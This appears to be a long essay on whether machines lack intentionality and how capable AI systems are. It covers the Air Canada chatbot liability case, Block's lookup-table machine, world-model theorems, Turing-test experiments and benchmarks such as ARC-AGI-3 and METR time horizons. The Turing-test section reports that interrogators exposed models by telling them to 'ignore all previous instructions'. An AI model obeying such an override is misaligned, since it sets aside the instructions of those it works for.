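Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022, after his grandmother died. On Air Canada's website, he asked a chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the same website, where the stated policy was that the airline didn't give the reduction to people who had already travelled. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

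Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which deals with small disputes. Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for the information the chatbot gave. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, said the airline was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

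Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. He didn't find that the chatbot had promised anything, though people sometimes describe the case as one in which a chatbot's promise bound a company. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and he lost money because he reasonably relied on what he read. None of this requires the chatbot to have meant or believed anything. Moffatt could have made much the same claim if the mistake had appeared in a printed table of fares.

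The case would have been different if Moffatt had needed to prove fraud, which normally requires somebody who knows that a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. If the chatbot can't know anything, and nobody at the airline knew about its mistake or was reckless about it, then nobody committed fraud. Here a conceptual limit has practical consequences because the law makes the result depend on someone's state of mind. The chatbot's inability to lie would protect the company rather than the customer, unless lawmakers changed the rule.

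### Signing contracts and holding office

Some acts work only because people accept them. Searle developed a theory of such acts in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), arguing that things like money, property, governments and marriages exist because people collectively treat one thing as counting as another. A piece of paper counts as money, and saying certain words at a ceremony counts as getting married. It is still an objective fact that someone owes rent or is married. Quillette (2025) gives employment and the title of emeritus professor as further examples.

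On Searle's theory, institutions can exist only if people have intentionality, but the things people give a status to don't need it. A dollar bill, for example, has none. So the theory doesn't seem to rule out a machine whose marks count as a signature. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, automated systems can already form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did, though the contract is between the people or companies that use the systems. For a machine to be a party itself, the law would have to allow it to own things and owe money, as companies can.

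Holding office seems harder for a machine, because an office brings duties. Searle thought that duties give people reasons to act, and something without intentionality can't recognise a reason. But a machine could still do what the duties require. Suppose a town makes a machine its mayor and treats the machine's mark on a building permit as the mayor's signature. The builder can start work, and the police won't stop him because they accept the permit. If they stopped accepting the machine's permits, it would lose the power to authorise building, even though nothing inside it had changed.

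The town might instead have a rule that only someone who understands the oath of office can be mayor. A machine that passed for human could then issue permits for years without really being mayor, just as a counterfeit note isn't really money even while shops accept it. If the town found out, a court might cancel every permit. Under this rule, lacking intentionality would limit what the machine could do, because the town had made understanding a condition of the office.

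Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put machines in a position to make commitments. We might also gradually come to accept such commitments. In The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Ned O'Gorman pointed out that we already often behave as though computers had beliefs and desires. Customers who see "I promise" on their screens every day might come to treat the chatbot itself as having promised. But this wouldn't help the widow much if the free month never came, unless the chatbot also had its own money to compensate her.

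## What capable behaviour requires inside a system

Searle supposed that the rule book in the Chinese Room works, but he didn't describe its contents. If the book could be a long list of ready-made answers, a machine might converse as well as we do without containing anything like understanding. If nobody could build such a list, a machine that converses well must contain something else, and we can ask how closely that resembles understanding.

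### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine designed to get through an hour-long Turing test by working from a list of conversations. The number of possible conversations is finite because people can type only so many sentences in an hour and English has only so many words. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every conversation in which the second speaker's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

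The machine has these conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the reply. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on until the hour is up.

Block thought that this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Yet it would have replied sensibly to anything else the judge might have typed, and behaviourists hold that this ability is enough for understanding. So if Block is right about the machine, behaviourism is false, and whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

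Ned Block claimed only that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour, looking up the responses, doesn't take intelligence. He accepted that a mind could be intelligent without working like ours. He imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to process information quite differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

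Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour already shows that it isn't intelligent, so we needn't look inside. A judge could, for example, ask about something that happened after the programmers finished. Block had considered this case and answered that an intelligent person living like Robinson Crusoe might not know the news either. And the machine can respond sensibly to any news the judge tells it during the test, because some conversation on the tape already includes it.

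In 2014 the computer scientist Drew McDermott questioned whether a machine that looks up its answers in a table is as stupid as it looks. He considered a program that models a human mind, which other software speeds up by working out all its answers in advance and storing them in a table. McDermott argued that if we would credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too, because it is only an optimised version of the same program. But the thinking may have taken place while the software worked out the answers, in which case the table does none.

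### How large the table would be

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 1,000 words is

10,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

There are about as many possible twenty-word strings as there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, so a lookup table with one entry per atom might not cover every first message a customer could send.

Most of these strings are gibberish, which the table could leave out. Block discussed an estimate that counts only sensible sentences. The psychologist George Miller had calculated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If we suppose, quite arbitrarily, that only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a conversation of 100 sentences could still go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. Even the possible six-sentence conversations would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The programmers could save space by storing shared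 openings only once, but not nearly enough.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a claim like that. This defends his conclusion well, but it doesn't help anyone build the machine.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended the Turing test against the objection that a machine could pass by looking up stored replies in a table. In 2007 he estimated how much information any physical device could store, and found that it was far too little for a table that would pass even quite a short test. A machine with a smaller table might pass by luck, if the judge typed only what the table covers, so passing doesn't strictly prove that a machine has a more general ability. But Shieber argued that the chance of such luck is too small to matter in practice.

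A machine could also use tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Block pointed out that many people do badly in long conversations because they get bored, misread things or ramble. He suggested that a modest table combined with tricks might do as well as most of us.

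This is a more serious worry for a company than the giant table, because thousands of customers complain about the price in much the same way, and stock replies would satisfy many of them. The table and tricks would be more likely to fail with the widow, because probably nobody has prepared a reply to her particular combination of facts. So we learn more about what is inside the chatbot from how it handles her than from how many customers it keeps.

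### The addition room

People's opinions of the Chinese Room depend on how they imagine its rule book, which nobody has seen. Levesque, a computer scientist, therefore examined the argument using a simpler room whose rule books we can describe exactly.

*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) describes an imaginary man who can't add but has to give the sums of lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. He uses a book, Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on, twenty levels deep. He turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and continues until he has used all twenty numbers and finds the sum printed there. He is looking up the answer, not adding.

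But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, even though each list of numbers would fit on one page. A partial book wouldn't work either. If it contained 10²⁰ of the sums, about as many as we could store, a list chosen at random would almost certainly not be in it.

Book B is more like a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, and instructions for working through the columns from right to left. To add 47 and 85, for instance, the man looks up 7 and 5 and finds 12. He writes down the 2 and carries the 1. He then looks up 4 and 8, finds 12, adds the 1 he carried, and writes 13 in front of the 2, which makes 132. Levesque says that a man who memorises Book B has learned to add. He would still be adding if the book used unfamiliar symbols instead of digits, though he might not realise it.

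Levesque also describes a Book C, which relies on a device that stores the sum of any two ten-digit numbers. Following this book still counts as addition, he argues, even though the device holds 10²⁰ entries, because the man breaks the problem into parts and combines the results by a method that would work for longer lists. He claims that nobody could build a book that gives the right answers to these lists unless the man who follows it is adding. He thinks it ludicrous to suppose that we could fake a conversation in Chinese if we can't fake sums.

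He is surely right that a good rule book for Chinese couldn't be like Book A, but it is less clear that he has refuted Searle. The man with Book B can add in the process sense, because he carries out the right procedure. But if he has never heard of numbers, it isn't obvious that his symbols are about numbers to him, any more than the Chinese symbols were about hamburgers. Searle could accept that a rule book for Chinese would also have to break questions into parts and combine the results, and still say that the man doesn't understand what anyone is talking about.

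Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines a system as knowing a subject if it can give an ever-growing number of independent answers without its description getting longer. A lookup table doesn't meet this definition because every new answer needs a new entry. People could ask the man in the Chinese Room to multiply any two numbers, so a finite rule book must contain a method of arithmetic, and Choi infers that the book knows arithmetic. Choi also concludes that syntax is enough for semantics wherever we can specify which answers are correct. But this relies on defining meaning as whatever arrangement of functions produces the correct answers, which Searle wouldn't accept. The definition of knowledge also implies, oddly, that a circuit that adds 64-digit numbers perfectly doesn't know addition, because longer numbers would need a bigger circuit.

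### What a compact program would need

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, used the giant table to argue against Penrose. If a finite table could hold every reply, then a program for choosing the replies exists, whatever Gödel's theorem implies about mathematicians. Anyone who thinks that no computer could pass the Turing test must therefore make a claim about resources, such as that every program that would pass needs an impossible amount of time or memory, or that a small one exists but nobody could ever find it. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence that only enormous programs would pass. He also thought there was little hope of proving this, since mathematicians can't yet prove conjectures about which problems are hard for computers, even though those conjectures are much better defined.

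Some of Searle's critics go further and say that to explain how a program small enough to exist could converse so well, we would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason, as we would expect a mind to do. By contrast, *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) treats the giant table as irrelevant to the philosophy of mind, because a machine with that much memory has to infer very little.

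Aaronson finds the critics' argument very interesting, but he is reluctant to conclude that a compact program would be sentient but a table giving the same answers wouldn't. His caution seems sensible, because although a compact program must contain structure that generates its answers, we can't tell from this alone what kind.

Block illustrates the difficulty with another example, in which a computer replaces the table. The computer stores the position, speed and charge of every particle in your body, and calculates what those particles would do when light from a screen reached your eyes. A robot it controls would type exactly what you would have typed. The computer needs no more equipment for a long conversation than for a short one, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block thought that when it imitated you doing philosophy, it was arguably only calculating the paths of particles.

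In another version, the robot's head contains a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a manual, also in Chinese, that describes how your mind works. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, he deduces from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and the robot makes it. He understands neither the question nor the answer. The system isn't crude, because the manual describes your whole psychology. Functionalists would ask whether its states cause one another as yours do, and Searle would say that this doesn't matter, a disagreement that the size of the program won't settle.

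### Speed

A program small enough to build may still run too slowly to be useful. If a chatbot ran a million times slower, a reply that now takes a second would take more than eleven days.

Dennett, who thought speed essential to intelligence, also wondered whether only a brain could be fast enough. He wrote that computers that do one thing at a time can't recognise complicated patterns quickly, even if their signals travel at the speed of light, so a fast mind needs an enormous number of parts working at once. One estimate put the brain's speed at 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times faster than the parallel computers of the 1980s. If the molecules inside each neuron also process information, the brain might be much faster still. Dennett admitted that this was speculative, but he was prepared to bet a considerable sum that anything that moved about the world as cleverly as C-3PO, the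 robot in *Star Wars*, was controlled by an organic brain.

Chatbots converse in real time, though they don't move around in the world. They run on silicon chips, and a single such chip can now carry out about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second.

The man in the Chinese Room would be far too slow to hold a conversation if he did a language model's calculations by hand. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word or part of a word. If the man did one of these a second without sleeping, he would need more than six thousand years to produce the first one.

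If Maudlin is right about the faster aliens, the man's slowness and the chatbot's speed don't show whether anything in the room, or the chatbot, understands Chinese. Slowness limits what a system can do whether or not its states are about anything.

### A theorem about world models

A capable system has something other than a lookup table, but we can't tell what from the size of such a table. For systems that pursue goals, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem in *General agents contain world models* that gives part of the answer.

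They describe the system's surroundings as a set of possible states. At each step the system, or agent, takes an action, and its surroundings change to a new state with a certain probability. A world model, as they define it, is a good estimate of all these probabilities. (Other people use the term more loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it covers many kinds of model, and none has to capture every aspect of the world.)

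The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent can see everything about the current state.
- For every goal in a large class, the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent, where *δ* is its failure rate.

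Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between two or more such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps, and *n* is the greatest depth at which the agent is reliable.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act in pursuit of each goal can approximate the probabilities without looking inside the agent or knowing how it was trained.

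Suppose a robot often has to get through a sticky door, and each push opens the door with a probability *p* that we don't know. We offer the robot a choice of two goals for its next ten pushes, returning it to its starting place after each one. It can aim for the door to open more than *r* times, or at most *r* times. The robot can't make the door any less sticky, so if it is competent it will choose whichever result is more likely, and its actions will show which goal it has chosen.

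We then repeat the offer with different values of *r*. Suppose the robot chooses "more than *r* times" when *r* is 6 or less, and "at most *r* times" when *r* is 7 or more. Its choices make sense only if *p* is between about 0.65 and 0.74. So we can find out roughly how sticky the door is without touching it or asking the robot for an estimate. With more pushes, we could be more exact.

In general, if *p* is the true probability of some change and *p̂* is the estimate we get from the agent's choices, then

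|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

If *p* is 0.7, *δ* is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the estimate is wrong by at most about 0.07. If it can handle goals with 10,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.007. So an agent that achieves very long goals often enough must have learned a lot about its surroundings, even if it often fails.

But the same formula allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If *p* is 0.001, the possible error at 101 steps is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could meet the standard without learning that the event ever happens. If a chatbot's work resembled this and one customer in a thousand wrote about a death, the chatbot might do its job well without knowing anything useful about bereaved customers.

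Agents that optimise only for the immediate result of their next action are also exempt. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely any action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about those probabilities.

They also ran an experiment in a randomly generated environment with twenty states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's requirements. The researchers still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents, and the models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

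The theorem covers environments much simpler than a conversation with a customer. Customers don't reveal everything they are thinking, and an offer they have already refused may annoy them the second time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything, and shows that it holds for a somewhat narrower range of goals.

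Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that an agent's choices encode a world model. The agent might not use the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

The theorem doesn't rule out a machine like Block's, a giant table that pairs every goal and every history with the best action. We could recover a world model from its choices just as we did from the robot's, though the table would contain no separate description of the door. We also need the argument from size to exclude this machine. If a capable agent must encode how its surroundings behave, and can't do so by listing what to do in every case, it must use a more compact encoding.

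### Looking inside networks

Researchers have looked for such structure in existing networks. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was given neither the board nor the rules, but it learned to continue the lists with moves that were almost always legal.

Li and colleagues then trained a second network, a probe, to identify which discs were where from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it succeeded most of the time. When they altered that activity as though a disc had changed colour, Othello-GPT's choices usually changed to suit the altered board. So the model contained something that tracked the board and affected its choices.

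Richens and colleagues point out that researchers have to train a probe, so it can be unclear how much of the structure was already in the network and how much came from the probe. Changing the network's activity and watching its moves helps, because the probe plays no part when Othello-GPT chooses a move. But the experiment used a simple game, and a record of the current board is less than the world model described in the theorem, because that model must also predict what each action will lead to.

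A network can also perform very well with a poor internal model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on directions for taxi journeys in New York. One trained on the shortest routes gave valid directions almost every time. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained many streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. When they forced the model to detour at about one turn in a hundred, it completed only about two thirds of its journeys.

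In a later study, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The model seemed to have learned rules that worked for the orbits it had seen, without learning what all orbits have in common.

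These results fit the theorem quite well. The taxi model couldn't recover from an unexpected turn, so it wasn't good at a wide range of goals, and the theorem didn't require it to have an accurate map. The lack of one caused no trouble on ordinary journeys but a lot on unusual ones. A chatbot might similarly respond well to customers who complain about the price, then go wrong after one unexpected remark because what it has learned doesn't form a coherent picture of the customer.

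More recent work examines how widely a model can use what it represents. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues argued that the representations a model can put into words form a global workspace, which is psychologists' term for a shared store of information available to many mental processes. If a chatbot has one, the fact that a customer's husband, the account holder, has died might affect both the tone of its message and what it does about the account. A system that responded to the word "died" with a stock condolence and then asked to speak to the account holder would not be using that fact in both ways.

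### What is ruled out

A machine that could handle whatever customers wrote over long conversations would need more than a list of replies, because no list could be long enough. If anything like the theorem holds for conversation, the machine would also have to contain a fair amount of information about how customers respond to what it does. So a capable machine probably needs internal structure that tracks the world, though a machine could handle common cases well without it, as ELIZA and the taxi model did.

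None of this shows that a capable machine must have original intentionality. Suppose the rule book in the Chinese Room includes an accurate map of New York, drawn in symbols that the man can't read. When someone in a taxi sends in a question about the route, he moves a counter across the map according to the rules and hands back the Chinese for "turn left". The taxi reaches its destination, even after a detour, because the map matches the streets, although the man doesn't know that it is a map or that the streets exist.

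Searle would say that the map is about New York only because someone drew it to be used that way. Some functionalists and causal theorists would disagree, at least if the map came from contact with the city and guided journeys through it. If such a map is enough for original intentionality, then lacking intentionality does limit what a machine can do, because a machine without intentionality would have no such map. But it would then be a mistake to describe any really capable machine as lacking intentionality.

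The taxi needs the same map to reach its destination whichever side is right about intentionality. Engineers who worry about the widow can likewise investigate whether the chatbot's model of customers includes people like her without first settling whether that model is really about anyone.

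## How the predicted limits have fared in tests

Researchers have tested many of the abilities that critics expected machines to lack. Harnad and French thought that questions about the world and the body would expose a machine. Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to fail at anything really new, Penrose thought they would lack mathematical insight, and Dreyfus thought they would miss what matters in an open-ended situation. Most of the tests had other purposes, so we have to check how closely each one matches the prediction.

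### Conversation

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used the kind of test Turing described in 1950. An interrogator exchanged messages with two witnesses at once on a split screen, knowing that one was a person and the other a machine. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to say which was the person. If nobody could tell the difference, interrogators would pick the machine about half the time. The 284 participants, who were undergraduates and people recruited online, played 1,023 games.

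Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of its games, so they found it more convincing than the real people it competed with. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56 per cent of its games. ELIZA, the psychiatrist program from 1966, won 23 per cent, which suggests that most interrogators were paying attention.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they were told to seem human but weren't given a character, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games and LLaMa only 38 per cent. GPT-4o, an older model, won 21 per cent without a character, no better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

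Harnad proposed asking a machine whether the moon was visible, or what had happened that morning. But in Jones and Bergen's tests, interrogators who asked about the weather or human experiences tended to do worst. Jones and Bergen point out that people have written a great deal about falling in love and feeling the wind on their faces, so a model can easily imitate such writing. They also included recent news stories in the models' instructions.

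The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all its previous instructions. The second trick may work because developers train models to follow instructions, so its success isn't necessarily evidence about understanding. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the Turing test measures how human a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is.

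Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got a very different result. They set no time limit, because Turing's criterion didn't include one. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that the five minutes people often quote come from a prediction Turing made about the year 2000. They also ran the game Turing used to introduce his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators misidentified the man and woman in 21 of 37 games, but mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human in only 1 of 37.

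Game length is probably not the main reason earlier models passed, though Temtsin and colleagues suspect the games were too short. Their games against the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average, and they found no significant link between a game's length and the interrogator's accuracy. When Jones and Bergen repeated their test with games of exactly 15 minutes, GPT-5 won 59 per cent and LLaMa 56 per cent. The model and its instructions seem more important. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and told it to write formally and in no more than two sentences, which is not how most students chat.

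Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, because models learn from much less Finnish than English and because Finns write very differently in casual conversation. They also changed how the model got its instructions, giving ChatGPT 5.2 the game description that the human players received and having it write its own instructions. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes each, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and when they judged by language they were wrong more often than right.

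This evidence is weaker than it looks. The model passed because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is more likely in a small experiment. The result of these 36 games is just about compatible with judges who would be right two-thirds of the time in the long run. Still, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own part, so the weakness Bergen noticed in older models had at least become less serious by 2026.

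Segersven had earlier found a failure closer to what French predicted. In a test among rock climbers that he ran with Ilkka Arminen, the model could use climbers' slang and state plenty of facts, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The Finnish judges weren't testing for membership of such a specialised group, so their result doesn't show that this weakness has gone. None of these games came close to the lifetime of conversation that Harnad required.

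### Unfamiliar games

Language models have read so much that it is hard to test them on something new. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to solve this problem with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games launched in March 2026. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares and no instructions. It has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning, then get through levels that combine these discoveries in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), 110 of the games are not publicly available, so developers can't simply train their models on them.

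The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a person took *h* actions to finish a level and the machine took *a*, the machine's score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)².

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a machine that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 and so scores 1 per cent. A machine that finished every level with twice as many actions as the person would score 25 per cent, so a low score can hide some success. At launch, the second best of ten first-time players set the human standard. The machine can think for any length of time between actions without affecting its score.

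According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people had solved every game, while no leading model had scored as high as 1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with the help of software that people had written for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Anyone who shared Landgrebe and Smith's view could reasonably have cited these results as evidence.

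Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for GPT-6 Astra because the result depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

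| Model (2026) | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last column needs explaining. In the official tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness kept the record of the game but discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score rose to 38.3 per cent. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level in the official tests. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted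 that settings available to every customer were fair, unlike software written for the benchmark.

By September the standard harness let a model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with it, and this is the figure to compare with Sol's 7.8. Astra's 99.9 per cent came from a harness that used OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in that harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent in December, again with a special set-up.

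ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It did this partly by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented. This was enough to win games it had not seen before, though Searle would say it is just more symbol manipulation, and he may be right.

The ARC-AGI-3 games may not have been entirely new to Opus 5, because Anthropic developed it after their format had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder reports some evidence of such training from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, its output included the hidden rules before its first move. But in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

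Landgrebe and Smith could also object that the rules of each game stay the same during play, whereas customers and the companies they deal with change their minds. This objection seems right. ARC-AGI-3 counts against the claim that machines can't cope with anything they haven't met before, but it doesn't show that they can cope with surroundings that keep changing.

### Research mathematics

No test score can refute Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, but someone who thinks mathematics takes an insight that computers lack would presumably expect them to do badly at research problems. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains original problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest section is Tier 4.

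When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent by September 2026, and that it then solved the last problem no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

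The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems. The errors might have lowered the early scores, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, but they can't explain most of the change. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved all the others would have scored 58 per cent, and the best model in 2025 scored about 5 per cent.

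A better objection is that FrontierMath checks only the final answer. A model may spot a pattern and guess the right number without being able to prove it, and a mathematician would hardly count that as insight. Unsolved problems are a better test, because the model can't have memorised an answer and other people can check the proof. OpenAI says that its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about whether loops in a network can together use every link exactly twice.

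Someone who shares Penrose's view could reply that any insight in these solutions came from the mathematicians whose work the models had read. If so, a machine can use other people's insight to solve problems that those people hadn't solved, and having none of its own has not limited it in the way we would have expected.

### Long tasks

A short maths problem and a long project can call for different abilities. To measure how long a task a model can complete, the research organisation METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes successfully in half of its attempts. The model itself may take much more or much less time.

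In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes. In March it corrected a fault in its statistical method, which lowered the figures for some recent models by up to a fifth. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Horizons have grown very fast, but it is still unclear how long the longest ones are.

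Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs. In METR's first study of time horizons, in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about an hour, but 80 per cent of the time only at tasks that take them about 15 minutes.

This gap can look like a sign that the model never really grasped what it was doing. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a duller explanation. Suppose that a worker has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, and that *T* is the length of task it completes half the time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

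2^(−*t*/*T*).

Suppose an AI system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, and succeeds half the time on tasks that take an hour. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, it must stick to tasks about a third as long (19 minutes), and to succeed 99 per cent of the time, to tasks about a seventieth as long (52 seconds). METR found a gap only a little larger than this. People who understand their work also make mistakes, and the same arithmetic would apply to them if they couldn't notice and correct those mistakes.

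Newer models have not closed the gap, but they can do longer tasks at the higher standard too. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling about every four months.

METR's tasks have clear goals, which makes them easy to mark but leaves out much of what Dreyfus was talking about. Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues tried one of the questions again with GPT-5.6 Sol, it did no better.

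These may be failures to tell what matters. An agent can write code and run experiments without noticing that the experiments don't answer an interesting question. That is close to what Dreyfus predicted, and it happened with capable models from 2026. But two projects are a very small sample, and human researchers often have their work rejected too. It would help to know how the same authors would have judged a new doctoral student given the same question and amount of time.

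### Knowing the definition

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models can't be relied on to use the concepts they can define. Students who can define a concept can usually use it, which is why teachers often ask for definitions. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme.

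*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to recognise, produce or edit examples of each concept. The "potemkin rate", the share of these questions that a model got wrong when it had got the definition right, was high for every model and in every subject. The paper calls this pattern "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

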